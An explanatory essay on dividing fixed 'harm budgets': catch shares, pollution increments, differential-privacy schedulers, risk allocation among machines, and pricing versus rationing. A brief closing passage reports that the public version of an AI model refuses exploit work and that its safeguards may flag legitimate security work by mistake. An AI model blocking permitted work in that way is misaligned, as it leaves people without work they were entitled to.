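Many fisheries have replaced the race with catch shares, which are a type of per-user share. Regulators give each fisher a portion of the total catch in advance, and the fisher can keep fishing until they reach it, according to the San Diego public broadcaster KPBS (2017). An owner in the example who is guaranteed 20 tonnes gains nothing by catching them faster than the others, and can wait for calm weather or a better price.

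In *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (2017), Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith tested whether this happens in practice. They analysed 39 US fisheries, according to Mongabay's *Protecting fish and fishers* (2017). Birkenbach explains in an article for Sea Grant, a US government marine research programme, that they compared each US catch-share fishery that had monthly data with a similar fishery that did not adopt catch shares at the same time. They measured how the spread of the catch over the year changed in each fishery, then averaged the differences between the paired fisheries across the country.

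The comparison matters because a season can lengthen for other reasons, such as a change in fish prices. If prices lengthen the season by two weeks in both fisheries, the difference between the two changes is zero, so none of the increase is attributed to catch shares. The method works only if the two fisheries would have changed in similar ways without catch shares. This is an assumption, because regulators did not choose at random which fisheries got them.

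Birkenbach and colleagues found that catch shares made fishing seasons longer on average. Smith told reporters that this was the first broad, systematic evidence that catch shares slow the race to fish. Seasons did not lengthen in every fishery. Where boats catch several species, some fishers may catch the less valuable ones faster to leave more time for the valuable ones. The study left out state-run fisheries, such as Alaskan salmon, and those without monthly catch data, such as Alaskan crab.

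Critics of catch shares mainly object that large companies accumulate them at the expense of small-scale fishers. They also argue that the shares do nothing to protect fish stocks. A study of season length cannot settle either point. For example, a fishery could have a long, calm season even if three companies owned the entire catch.

People disagree about how to make the first allocation. Regulators commonly base each boat's share on its past catches, which protects people who have invested in the fishery but also rewards those who raced hardest. If regulators in the example had used the season with one bigger boat, its owner would have received a permanent share about twice as large as anyone else's. Owners who expect such a rule also have a reason to race harder before it takes effect. Equal shares would avoid these problems, but an owner who depends entirely on fishing would get the same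 share as one who goes out twice a year.

If the existing boats hold all the shares, people who join the fishery later also have to buy or rent from them, just as the third plant had to bargain with the first two. EPA's proposal for permits that plants could sell would have had the same effect. Trading would help the increment reach the plants that could make most use of it, but the first plants would receive money for something the government had given them.

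### The case for first-come rationing, and the case against

Many regulators have kept first-come rationing for good reasons. It is simple, because the operator needs to know only the order of the requests and the remaining budget. Officials do not have to decide whether a paper mill is worth more than a cement works, a decision that invites lobbying and lawsuits. It also avoids wasting budget by reserving it for factories that may never be built or for catch-share owners who may not fish.

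This last advantage is limited, because applicants can also reserve budget and leave it unused. Plant A held a permit for twice what it emitted, so half of that budget went unused. The company made that choice for its own benefit, whereas the manager of a public reserve can at least consider other applicants.

The objection to first-come rationing depends on whether the budget refills. When it does, as in a fishery, everyone competes again each season and the rule rewards speed, so participants spend money on being fast. Most of that spending doesn't increase what the group receives. When the budget doesn't refill, as with the air increment, the rule rewards those who happened to arrive first for as long as they stay. A cleaner or more useful plant that applies ten years later has to pay them or go elsewhere.

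A company could deliberately shut out a rival under either limit, but doing so would be expensive. To use up an air pollution increment, it would have to design a real plant, model its pollution, commit to the best available controls and obtain a permit. A fishing company would need enough boats to catch most of the limit. Requests to an AI service can cost very little, so an attacker could probably exhaust a first-come, first-served budget more easily than these two cases suggest.

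First-come rationing also works well early on, which makes it hard to replace. While plenty of the increment is left, everyone who applies can get a permit, so nobody has much reason to object. Stensvaag warns that this can create a false sense of security. By the time the increment runs short, existing plants have built their businesses around their permits and will resist any new rule that cuts what they were given. A regulator that wants a reserve therefore has to set it aside while there still seems to be enough.

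## Fair shares of a privacy budget in model training

A privacy budget is also a harm budget in the strict sense, but it never refills, unlike an air pollution increment, which becomes available again when a plant closes. A company that trains many models on the same personal data has to divide that budget among its teams. Computer scientists have designed several ways to do this and proved what each guarantees, but they have tested them mainly in simulations and on experimental systems.

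### How each model uses up the budget

An attacker who studies a model can sometimes work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct sensitive details about that person. Adding noise during training limits this leakage, and ε measures how much can still occur. Tholoniat, Cidon and colleagues note in *DPack* (2022) that a large company may train thousands of models a week on user data. It might use one stream of emails to train models for autocomplete, spam detection and ad targeting, and an attacker who collects several of these models can learn more than any one of them reveals.

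*Privacy Budget Scheduling* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2021) presents PrivateKube, a system that tracks and divides this budget. It extends Kubernetes, a program that assigns computing jobs to machines in a data centre. PrivateKube splits incoming data into blocks, for example one per day, and gives every block the same privacy budget. A pipeline, the series of steps that trains one model or calculates one statistic, requests some budget from each block it needs. With daily blocks, a model that learns from the past week's data draws on seven budgets. When a block has no budget left, PrivateKube retires it.

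PrivateKube reserves the budget before a pipeline reads any data and deducts it just before the finished model leaves the system. If the pipeline fails in between, the reserved budget goes back to the block. Nobody outside the system has seen a result, so the failure leaves no doubt about the harm, unlike a lost reply from a payment service.

Each new block of data comes with its own budget, so the company can keep training models, but not on blocks whose budget is used up. How well this protects people depends on what the company treats as one record. If each click is a record, every click is protected, but the fact that someone reads about the same illness every day may still leak. PrivateKube can instead keep one budget for everything a person ever contributes. This protection is much stronger, but once that budget runs out, the company can't train on anything the person does afterwards.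 A compromise is to protect all of a person's activity within a single day.

### Why processor schedulers fail

Schedulers for shared computers often use max-min fairness, which makes the smallest share as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. If three users want 2, 5 and 8 units of a 10-unit resource, they get 2, 4 and 4. Dominant Resource Fairness extends this to jobs that need several resources. It compares users by their dominant share, the largest fraction each takes of any single resource. A user with 30% of the processors and 10% of the memory has a dominant share of 30%.

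Luo and colleagues explain why a scheduler that divides everything among the users who are present doesn't work for privacy. Two teams might each get half of a block's budget on Monday, leaving nothing for a team that arrives on Tuesday. This hardly matters with processors, because Monday's jobs finish and free the machines, but spent privacy budget can't be recovered.

The method also assumes that users benefit from getting part of what they requested. In the example above, the users who wanted 5 and 8 units got 4 each. If the units were processor time, their jobs would just run more slowly, but a team that has tuned its training for a certain ε may have no use for a smaller one. Luo and colleagues therefore treat every request as all-or-nothing, though they accept that other assumptions would be reasonable too.

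### Releasing the budget one share at a time

Their method, Dominant Private Block Fairness (DPF), locks the budget and releases it gradually. The operator chooses a number N, and a fair share of a block is the block's total budget divided by N, or ε/N. It then works as follows:

1. A new block starts with its whole budget locked.
2. Each pipeline that arrives unlocks one fair share in every block it requests, however much or little it asks for. After N such arrivals, the block's whole budget is unlocked.
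3. The scheduler ranks the waiting pipelines by dominant share, which here means the largest fraction of any one block's budget that a pipeline requests. The smallest goes first. If two pipelines tie, the scheduler compares their next-largest fractions.
4. The scheduler goes down the list and grants a pipeline's full request if every block involved has enough unlocked budget. Otherwise it grants nothing, leaves that pipeline waiting and tries the next.

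Luo and colleagues give an example with three pipelines and two blocks, where a fair share is 1 unit of each block. Pipeline 1 requests 0.5 units of block 1 and 1.5 of block 2. Its arrival unlocks only 1 unit in each block, so it waits. Pipeline 2 then arrives and requests 1 unit of each block, and its arrival raises the unlocked budget to 2 units in each. Pipeline 2 ranks first because its largest request is 1 unit, compared with 1.5 for pipeline 1. After the scheduler grants pipeline 2's request, each block has 1 unlocked unit left, which is still less than the 1.5 units pipeline 1 needs from block 2.

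Pipeline 3 requests 1.5 units of block 1 and 1 of block 2, and its arrival brings both blocks back to 2 units. The larger requests of pipelines 1 and 3 tie at 1.5, so the scheduler compares their smaller requests, 0.5 and 1, and grants pipeline 1's request. That leaves 1.5 units of block 1 and 0.5 of block 2. Pipeline 3 must wait until another arrival unlocks more of block 2.

If N is 3, no more budget will unlock and pipeline 3 will never run. First-come rationing would have granted the same two pipelines with less waiting. Holding budget back helps when an early request is very large. If pipeline 1 had requested all 3 units of both blocks, first-come rationing would have given it everything, whereas DPF would have kept it waiting and granted pipelines 2 and 3.

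### What the four guarantees cover

Luo and colleagues prove that DPF has four properties, which they adapt from earlier work on dividing resources fairly. One, the sharing incentive, guarantees that a pipeline gets its budget immediately if it is among the first N to request each of its blocks and asks for no more than a fair share of any of them. This is because its arrival unlocks at least as much budget as it needs, and waiting pipelines with larger requests rank behind it. In the example, only pipeline 2 meets both conditions.

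The guarantee covers only the first N pipelines, which is why Tholoniat and colleagues, several of whom also worked on PrivateKube, call this idea of fairness "somewhat arbitrary". The guarantee also does little for teams with large models. In a test on Amazon reviews, each block had a budget of 10 and the models needed between 0.5 and 5. If N is 400 and privacy losses simply add up, a fair share is 0.025, so none of those models would qualify for the guarantee.

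DPF is also strategy-proof if extra budget is worthless to a pipeline, meaning that no pipeline gains by misstating how much it needs. Asking for more can only lower its rank, and asking for less gets it an amount it can't use. But the researchers' own measurements suggest that extra budget is useful. When they protected each user's whole history and trained on 2.5 million reviews, raising ε from 0.5 to 5 increased a model's accuracy from 57% to 68%. A team that needs half a fair share therefore has good reason to request a full one, which it would still get immediately.

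Dynamic envy-freeness means that, except in ties, no pipeline would do better with the budget that another received while both were present. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it compares pipelines only in pairs. Suppose one pipeline needs 3 units to train a model, and 30 small pipelines take 0.1 units each while it waits. Under this definition it envies none of them, since 0.1 units would be no use to it, even though together they took the 3 units it needed.

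The last property, Pareto efficiency, means the scheduler can't use the unlocked budget to help one pipeline without taking from another. It does not cover locked budget. If N is 100 and only 40 pipelines ever request a block, 60% of its budget stays locked. The people in the data keep more privacy, but the company trains fewer models. In simulations with several blocks, DPF granted fewer pipelines when N was very large because some blocks received too few requests to unlock their full budgets.

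Luo and colleagues also designed a version that unlocks budget over time. If a company deletes data after a year, for example, a third of each block's budget is unlocked after four months. Unlocking no longer depends on the number of requests, but this version loses the sharing incentive. A pipeline that asked for only a fair share may never run, because a stream of smaller pipelines can keep taking the newly unlocked budget first.

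### A team that files many requests

DPF gives shares to pipelines rather than to the teams that submit them. Suppose a block has 10 units and N is 10, so a fair share is 1 unit. If one team submits the first ten pipelines and each needs 1 unit, the scheduler grants them all immediately and the block is used up. Other teams get nothing, just as they might under first-come rationing. Strategy-proofness covers only lies about how much a pipeline needs, so it does not prevent this.

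A team can also use small requests to unlock budget for a large one. To get 5 units, it could first submit five trivial pipelines that ask for 0.01 units each. Each arrival unlocks 1 unit, so the five pipelines and the large request together unlock 6 units, of which 5.95 remain after the trivial pipelines run. The large request is then granted unless a smaller one is waiting for the same budget.

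Luo and colleagues assume that programmers follow the system's rules and that no pipeline uses more budget than the scheduler grants it. But they expect programmers to ask for more budget than they need in order to build better models, so they wanted strategy-proofness. This trust is reasonable within one company, where a manager can ask why a team submitted five trivial pipelines, but much less so when strangers share the budget and some may want to drain it.

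### How many pipelines ran

In the simplest test, three-quarters of the pipelines requested 1% of a single block's budget and the rest requested 10%. First-come rationing granted the requests of 28 pipelines. Round robin, which splits the unlocked budget evenly among waiting pipelines, granted up to 38, but at high values of N it gave many pipelines only part of what they needed. DPF granted up to 100.

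No method could grant more than 100 pipelines, and reaching 100 means granting only small ones, so DPF refused every large pipeline when it achieved that score. First-come rationing granted 28, a total that 8 large pipelines and 20 small ones would reach while using the whole budget. A company might reasonably prefer those 8 large models to 80 more summary statistics. When all the pipelines were the same size, the two methods granted the same number and first-come rationing was slightly faster.

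The operator controls this balance through N. With N at 1, the first pipeline to arrive unlocks the whole budget, and DPF works like first-come, first-served. Raising N favours small pipelines and makes others wait longer.

Luo and colleagues also replayed 50 days of Amazon reviews with about 300 pipelines a day, a mix of summary statistics and models that classify reviews. The improvement over first-come rationing depended on what the system protected:

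| What the system protects | Pipelines granted by DPF | Increase over first-come rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Each review | 13,800 | 67% |
| Each user's activity in one day | 10,400 | 75% |
| Each user's whole history | 6,700 | 17% |

About 15,000 pipelines arrived in total, so even with DPF, protecting whole histories meant refusing more than half of them.

Measuring privacy loss more accurately sometimes made a bigger difference than dividing the budget more fairly. Adding up the privacy loss, ε, of each release is safe but usually overstates the combined loss. Rényi differential privacy, a tighter method, accounts for the kind of noise in each release. With this method, the combined loss from many similar releases grows roughly with the square root of their number, so 100 releases count about ten times as much as one, not 100 times. Tholoniat and colleagues give an example in which three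 different releases have a combined ε of 7.8 by the simple method and 5.5 by the tighter one.

In Luo and colleagues' simulations, DPF granted more than 17 times as many pipelines with Rényi accounting as with simple addition. Even first-come rationing with Rényi accounting did better than DPF without it. The gain on the Amazon reviews was only 29%, but Rényi accounting allowed some large models to run, while simple addition gave budget only to small pipelines. An operator whose budget keeps running out should check whether its accounting overstates privacy loss before redesigning the queue.

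### Fairness against total output

Because DPF ranks a pipeline by its largest request from any one block, it can favour pipelines that use many blocks. Suppose three blocks have 1 unit each. One pipeline requests 0.6 units from all three, and three other pipelines request 0.7 units from one block each. DPF grants the first pipeline, which leaves too little for any of the others. DPack, a scheduler by Tholoniat and colleagues, adds up each pipeline's requests across all blocks. The total is 1.8 units for the first pipeline and 0.7 for each of the others, so DPack grants the other three.

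DPack is designed to run as many pipelines as possible. Finding the best combination is a form of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Exact solutions quickly become impractical as the problem grows. In one test with seven blocks, the exact solver never finished when given more than 200 pipelines. DPack instead ranks pipelines by their value per unit of budget. In tests small enough to solve exactly, it stayed within 23% of the best result.

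Tholoniat and colleagues had no records of real privacy requests from a company, so they adapted a log of computing jobs at Alibaba, with each job's memory use as a stand-in for its ε. DPack granted 1.3 to 1.7 times as many pipelines as DPF on these jobs. It granted about as many as DPF on the Amazon reviews, where most pipelines made similar requests.

In one run on the Alibaba jobs, the researchers set a fair share at one-fiftieth of the budget. Of the pipelines that DPF granted, 90% had requested a fair share or less, compared with 60% for DPack. The researchers present this difference as a trade-off for efficiency, but DPack also granted 45% more pipelines overall. For every 100 pipelines that DPF granted, DPack granted 145. The number that had requested a fair share or less therefore fell only slightly, from 90 to 87, while the number of larger requests granted rose from 10 to 58.

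DPack also lets the company give more weight to pipelines it values more, much like a priority rule. When the researchers assigned random weights to the Amazon pipelines, DPack produced 9% to 50% more total value than DPF.

In *DPBalance*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) consider fairness between analysts instead of between pipelines. Their system is for federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model without sending their raw data to a central server. In their example, Alice and Bob each have two pipelines, and two blocks have 1 unit of budget each. Alice's first pipeline requests 0.5 units from the first block and 0.3 from the second, and her other pipeline requests 0.3 and 0.5. Bob's first pipeline requests 0.4 and 0.3, and his other pipeline requests 0.3 from each block.

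DPF grants both of Bob's pipelines because their largest requests are smaller than those of Alice's pipelines. That leaves 0.3 units of block 1 and 0.4 of block 2, so neither of Alice's pipelines can run. Granting the first pipeline from each analyst instead would run the same number of pipelines, leave less budget unused, and let one of Alice's pipelines run.

DPBalance divides the budget among analysts, then divides each analyst's portion among their pipelines. An analyst therefore can't get a larger portion just by submitting more pipelines, which largely fixes this weakness in DPF. However, an analyst who registers under two names could still get two portions.

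The operator balances fairness against efficiency with a setting called β. In a simulation, raising β from 0 to 5 reduced cumulative efficiency by 38% and increased cumulative fairness by 119%. The researchers devised both measures. Efficiency here means the sum of the analysts' dominant shares, rather than the number of pipelines, and is adjusted for waiting time and for how well the data suits each model.

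In the main version of DPBalance, the sharing incentive and envy-freeness hold when β is above 1 but not when it is between 0 and 1. The paper's efficiency-first setting is 0.5, so it guarantees neither. Even with β above 1, DPBalance is only weakly strategy-proof. An analyst who lies about their needs may still gain, though they also lose some budget in other blocks.

### Sharing answers as well as budget

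When a scheduler grants budget to one team, less is left for everyone else. But if several analysts want the same statistic, one answer can serve them all and use budget only once. *Budget Sharing for Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy* (Pujol, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies organisations that collect everyone's questions in advance and then publish one set of noisy answers.

They propose three criteria for sharing a budget in this way. The sharing incentive means that no analyst should expect larger errors than they would get by using their own share of the budget alone. Non-interference means that a new analyst, who brings an extra share of the budget, should not increase anyone else's error. Adaptivity means that the method should respond to the questions analysts ask. Without it, an organisation could satisfy the other two criteria by always publishing the same table, even if it suited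 nobody.

In their example, Alice, Bob and Carol each have a third of a budget of ε = 1 for data on COVID-19 deaths in 11 age groups. Alice and Bob want the count for every group, and Carol wants only the total. If they work separately, the expected squared error is 198 each for Alice and Bob and 18 for Carol. (The researchers describe these figures as numbers of people, but their formula gives squared errors.) If the three pool their budgets and publish the 11 counts, the error is 22 for everyone. Alice and Bob gain a lot, but Carol has to add up 11 noisy counts and does worse than she would alone, which violates the sharing incentive.

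A new analyst can also increase the error for the others. Suppose Alice and Bob both want only the total, and together they have two-thirds of the budget. By the same formula, their squared error is 4.5. Carol then joins with the remaining third and asks for all 11 counts. A method that minimises all three analysts' combined error would publish the counts, and the squared error for Alice and Bob would rise to 22.

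Pujol and colleagues' Waterfilling Mechanism prevents both problems. It puts each analyst's share towards the questions that analyst needs answered, then pools the budget for identical questions and answers each one once. If ten analysts want the same count and ε is 1, the squared error is 2, compared with about 20 if each got a separate answer and they combined the results. The researchers prove that, for counts and sums, adding an analyst never increases anyone's expected error.

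The method requires all the questions in advance. *Multi-Analyst Differential Privacy for Online Query Answering* (Pujol, Sun and colleagues, 2022) shows that sharing is much harder when questions arrive one at a time. Suppose Alice asks a long series of questions that would use more than her half of the budget. If Bob later asks the same questions, he can reuse her answers, so the operator could safely have spent Bob's half on answering Alice. If Bob asks about different people, he needs his half. The operator has to decide whether to spend Bob's half before knowing what he will ask.

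An operator that always protects Bob's share can answer fewer questions. Pujol and colleagues prove that the maximum number of answers for any one analyst is inversely proportional to the number of analysts raised to the power of two-thirds. If eight analysts have equal shares, each can count on only a quarter as many answers as the whole budget could support.

One way around this limit is to control the order of questions. Under a round-robin rule, nobody can ask a second question until everyone has asked one, so Alice can't use up the budget before Bob starts. But everyone has to wait if one analyst has no question ready, so a hostile analyst could block the others by asking nothing, without using any budget. The researchers also propose choosing the next analyst at random, which is less rigid but can still cause delays.

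### Separate budgets and collusion

An organisation could avoid most of these conflicts by giving each analyst a full budget instead of a share of one. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) treats a single budget for all users as the safer choice, because its protection holds even if users combine everything they learn. Many groups sharing one budget will often use it up very quickly, though. Separate budgets last longer, but they protect people only as long as the groups do not share their findings.

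*DProvDB* (2023), a design for a database with many analysts, limits the privacy loss both for each analyst and for all of them together. If five analysts each use up a budget of ε = 1 and then collude, the combined loss is at least 1 and at most 5. It can stay near 1 only if the answers they received largely repeat the same information.

*LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) describes a working system that gives each analyst a separate budget and restores it after a set period. One analyst can't use up another's budget, and anyone who runs out can continue after the reset. But analysts still have the earlier answers, so the privacy loss keeps adding up. If the limit were ε = 1 a month and a person's record stayed in the data for a year, the loss from one analyst's answers could reach ε = 12. The system also assumes that analysts do not collude. If ten did, the total could reach ε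 = 120.

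## Putting a price on risk when machines share one safety limit

The schedulers for privacy budgets mostly favour small requests. Engineers who plan for aircraft, robots and driverless cars have instead tried giving each machine as much risk as it can use well, sometimes by putting a price on risk. The shared limit is the highest acceptable chance that anything fails during a mission, and it resets for each mission. It is a harm budget in the strict sense, though it counts every failure as equally bad.

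### Splitting one limit into many

Suppose an operator accepts a 4% chance that at least one of two machines fails. It is hard to calculate that chance directly, because it depends on how the failures are related. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, by Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), uses a simpler condition called risk allocation. Each possible failure gets its own limit, d₁, d₂ and so on, and the limits may not add up to more than the total, S:

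d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ ≤ S.

Adding the machines' risks together is safe because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. This rule is called the union bound, or Boole's inequality. If two machines each have a 2% chance of failing on a mission, the sum is 4%, but it counts twice any mission in which both fail. The true chance that at least one fails is 4% if they never fail on the same mission, 3.96% if their failures are independent, and 2% if they always fail together.

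The method is therefore conservative, and it leaves the most allowed risk unused when failures coincide. With 50 machines that always fail together, the true chance of a failure is one-fiftieth of the limit. Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are closer to the opposite case, where failures never coincide. With a limit of 1% and independent failures, they put the true chance at about 0.99%.

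The sum of the machines' chances of failing is also the average number of failures per mission, whether or not the failures are correlated. A 4% limit allows an average of four failures per 100 missions, even if they come in pairs. But each machine's estimate has to be right. If a storm triples every machine's chance of failing and the planner has not allowed for it, the total will be wrong, just as correlated losses pushed Mohammadi's fleet over its limit.

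### Why equal shares waste risk

A racing driver might accept a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Ono and colleagues point out that a good driver would stay well clear of the wall on the straights and cut close at the corner, where the same risk saves more time, instead of keeping the same safety margin all the way round.

One test of this idea used a simulated vehicle that had to get around an obstacle with at most a 1% chance of failure. Over 100 runs with the obstacle in different places, equal shares led to an average failure chance of 0.022%. About 98% of the limit went unused, probably because equal shares set risk aside for moments when the vehicle was nowhere near the obstacle. Optimising the shares brought the failure chance to 0.96% and reduced the control effort by about 8%, but took 55 seconds to calculate instead of 0.4.

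In an invented example, two machines share a 4% risk limit, and d₁ and d₂ are their shares in percentage points. A machine with a larger share can work faster, which lowers its running cost. The running costs, in thousands of dollars, are 1/d₁ for machine 1 and 9/d₂ for machine 2.

| Share of machine 1 | Share of machine 2 | Cost of machine 1 | Cost of machine 2 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
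| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 3.60 | 4.27 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.00 | 2.57 | 4.57 |

With equal shares, allowing slightly more risk lowers machine 2's cost at a rate of 9/d₂², or $2,250 per percentage point, but lowers machine 1's at a rate of only 1/d₁², or $250. Moving risk from machine 1 to machine 2 therefore lowers the total cost until the two rates are equal. This happens at shares of 1 and 3, where both rates are $1,000 per point and moving risk in either direction would raise the total.

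### Finding the split with a price

An operator who knows both cost formulas can calculate this split directly. *Market-based Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems* (Ono and Williams, 2009) describes a method that works without that knowledge. A central program announces a price for risk. Each machine works out the share that minimises its own cost plus what it would pay for the risk, and reports only that share. The program raises the price if the shares add up to more than the limit, and lowers it if they add up to less. Economists call this process tâtonnement, French for feeling one's way.

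In the example, at a price of p thousand dollars per point, machine 1 would use 1/√p points and machine 2 would use 3/√p. At $250 per point, they would use 2 and 6, for a total of 8, twice the limit of 4. At $640, they would use 1.25 and 3.75, 1 point over the limit. At $1,000, they would use 1 and 3, which meets the limit, so the program stops.

The final price is called the shadow price of the limit because it measures how much a slightly looser limit would save. Raising the limit from 4% to 4.1% would reduce the lowest possible total cost from $4,000 to about $3,900. The operator can then decide whether saving $100 is worth an extra 0.1% chance of failure.

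In *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement*, Ono and Williams (2009) tested the method on a simulated water tanker and reconnaissance plane fighting a forest fire. Both aircraft work better at low altitude, but flying low is riskier. The researchers penalized height above the fire 100 times as heavily for the tanker, and the tanker received 99.2% of the shared risk limit, which was set at 0.1%. The total penalty was within 0.01% of the result from a central calculation.

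Ono and Williams also sped up the search for the price by using Brent's method, a standard numerical technique. With eight machines, it took 38 seconds, not counting communication delays, compared with 319 for central planning and 798 for adjusting the price in proportion to the excess demand. They prove in *Decentralized Chance-constrained Finite-horizon Optimal Control* (2010) that their version of the problem has an optimal solution and that the method can find it.

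The price must be adjustable. In the example, a fixed price of $250 would let the machines take a total of 8% risk between them. Ono and colleagues tested a planner with a fixed penalty for hitting an obstacle but no limit on the chance of hitting it. With a penalty of 10, the chance of failure ranged from 9.6% to 100%, depending on where the obstacle was. In some runs, the planner's route went straight through the obstacle despite the penalty.

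The method also needs demand to change smoothly with the price, which all-or-nothing requests prevent. Suppose two identical machines each need 3 points or none, and the budget covers only one of them. At a low price they request 6 points in total, and at a high price they request none. At the price where 3 points and none are equally good for each machine, the operator still has to choose one machine some other way, such as by lottery.

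### Cars that share a collision limit

*Multi-Agent Chance-Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path with Application to Risk-Aware Intelligent Intersection*, by Khonji, Alyassi and colleagues (2022), applies a shared limit to simulated driverless cars. A central controller adds up the collision risk at each point where two paths cross and keeps the total within the limit. The controller searches directly for the best combination of moves, without putting a price on risk.

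When each car could either go or wait, the controller let 156 cars through per minute with a 1% limit, compared with 82 under first-come rationing. With a 0.01% limit, the figures were 110 and 82. The first-come version applied the limit to each car's move separately, so it may have taken more total risk even though it let fewer cars through.

The limit was looser than it sounds because the controller in these runs made a new plan every second, and each plan could use the full 1%. If every plan did, the intersection would average 36 collisions an hour. A real operator would also need a limit for the day or the year.

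Khonji and colleagues then simulated an endless stream of cars from the north and south, and one car from the west that wanted to turn left. When the controller gave no weight to waiting time, the turning car never entered the intersection, because letting it through would have held up too many others. Once the controller gave waiting time enough weight, the car entered after ten rounds of planning.

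### Who gains from the efficient split

Minimizing total cost can be unfair to some users even if nobody waits forever. In the two-machine example, moving from equal shares to shares of 1 and 3 lowers machine 2's cost by $1,500 but raises machine 1's by $500. This does not matter if one company owns both machines, but if they have different owners, the outcome depends on who receives the money paid for the risk.

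Suppose the operator gives each owner 2 points and lets them trade. Machine 1's owner sells 1 point for $1,000, which covers the machine's whole running cost and leaves the owner $500 better off than before the trade. Machine 2's owner pays $1,000 and saves $1,500, also gaining $500. If the operator instead sells all 4 points at the same price and keeps the money, the points are split the same way, but each owner is $1,500 worse off than with free equal shares.

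Neither arrangement pays the people whom the machines might hurt. A machine with a larger share of the risk can put the people around it in more danger. If both firefighting aircraft had crews, the tanker's crew would face about 124 times the risk of the other crew. The tanker's crew might accept this on a shared mission, but residents under a delivery company's flight path have less reason to accept a higher risk.

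### Exaggerated need

In Ono and Williams's method, the price is only a number in a calculation, and the machines don't pay it. That works when every machine reports honestly. If machine 1 acts as though its cost were 81/d₁, it gets 3 points and machine 2 gets 1. Machine 1's true cost falls from $1,000 to $333, but machine 2's rises from $3,000 to $9,000. A faulty or hijacked machine could take nearly the whole limit this way.

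Real payments remove the reason to exaggerate, but they give large buyers a reason to understate their needs. Suppose machine 2 acts as though its cost were 1/d₂. The price then settles at $250, and each machine gets 2 points. Machine 2's running cost rises to $4,500, but it pays $500 for risk instead of $3,000, so it spends $5,000 overall instead of $6,000. The two machines' combined running cost rises back to $5,000, as with equal shares. Ono and Williams rule this out by assuming that no machine can influence the price. That assumption is reasonable with thousands of small buyers, but not with two.

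### When equal rations work better than prices

Even honest buyers differ in how much they can pay. The economist Martin Weitzman's 1977 paper, *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective…?*, examines when prices work better for a scarce good and when equal rations do. It considers goods such as medical help and legal aid, whose fair distribution society may value for its own sake.

In his model, the ideal is for people to get what they would buy if everyone had the same income. Weitzman scores each system by the average squared gap between what people get and this ideal. Equal rations ignore differences in need. Prices respond to need, but also to income. Prices therefore come closer to the ideal when

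V(need) > B²p² × V(λ),

where V is the variance (a measure of spread), λ is how much an extra dollar matters to a person, p is the market price and B is how strongly purchases respond to price. Prices work better when needs vary widely, and rations work better when incomes are very unequal.

Suppose four users share 40 units. Two need 6 each and two need 14 each. In each pair, one user is rich and buys 2 units more than they need, and the other is poor and buys 2 fewer. With a ration of 10 each, every user is off by 4 units, for a score of 16 (the error squared). With prices, each user is off by 2, for a score of 4. Now suppose two users need 9 and two need 11, but income shifts purchases by 5. A poor user who needs 11 units buys 6, and a rich one who needs 9 buys 14, so prices score 25, while rations score 1.

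Weitzman also notes that a higher market price favours rationing, because income then matters more. So if a regulator tightens a safety limit and the price of risk rises, the case for equal rations gets stronger. But smaller rations are also more likely to fall short of what an all-or-nothing request needs.

The model assumes that need and income are unrelated and leaves out what happens to the money buyers pay. Weitzman warns that this "might just be the most relevant consideration of all". He also notes that letting people sell their rations makes both buyer and seller better off, but does not necessarily get more of the good to those who need it most.

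The operator of a harm budget could combine the two systems by selling each user a small allowance at a low price and the rest at the market price. Ration shops in India similarly sell households a limited amount of certain goods at a low fixed price. *Can Rationing Increase Welfare?* models these shops and finds that a government interested only in efficiency would never use them, but one that cares about welfare might, to help poorer households and protect them from price rises.

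### What a rich attacker could buy

Weitzman measures need by how much people buy compared with others with the same income, so an attacker who buys risk only to keep it from others appears to need it badly.

A market price makes a depletion attack more expensive than it is under first-come rationing, where an attacker could take the same points for nothing by arriving first. In the example with two machines, an attacker who wants 2 of the 4 points has to outbid the owners, which raises the price to $4,000 per point, so the attacker pays $8,000. The attack also doubles the machines' running costs, from $4,000 to $8,000. Taking 3 points would cost the attacker $48,000.

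This protection depends on how much the other users can pay. If neither owner could afford more than $2,000 per point, the attacker could buy all 4 points for slightly more than $8,000 and stop both machines. Users with little money are therefore the cheapest to shut out. A rival company might also profit from the attack if it would earn more than that while the machines stood idle.

An operator that sells shares of the risk budget has little reason to object when an attacker buys them up, because the purchases raise its income and failures become less likely if the attacker leaves the shares unused. A cap on each account's purchases would help, unless the attacker buys through several accounts.

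If the owners hold the shares and can trade them, the attacker has to pay the owners instead. An attacker who bought 2 points at $4,000 each would pay them $8,000, which is more than the $4,000 increase in the owners' running costs. But the customers who rely on the machines would get slower service and none of the money.

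## Priority access to AI with dangerous cyber skills

OpenAI and Anthropic ration their strongest hacking capabilities by who the user is and what the work is for, whereas a market price would allocate the risk to whoever pays most for it. This priority rule resembles a harm budget but isn't one, because neither company's published rules cap the total harm that these capabilities may cause or set an amount that each use deducts from a cap.

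Rationing by person is attractive here because attackers and defenders need the same skills. Someone hired by a bank to test its security by breaking into its systems needs much the same help as a thief.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

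The public version of Astra reviews code for security flaws and patches them. It refuses more advanced work, such as writing proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A proof of concept is a minimal demonstration that a flaw is real, while a full exploit uses the flaw to steal data or take control. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may flag legitimate work by mistake.

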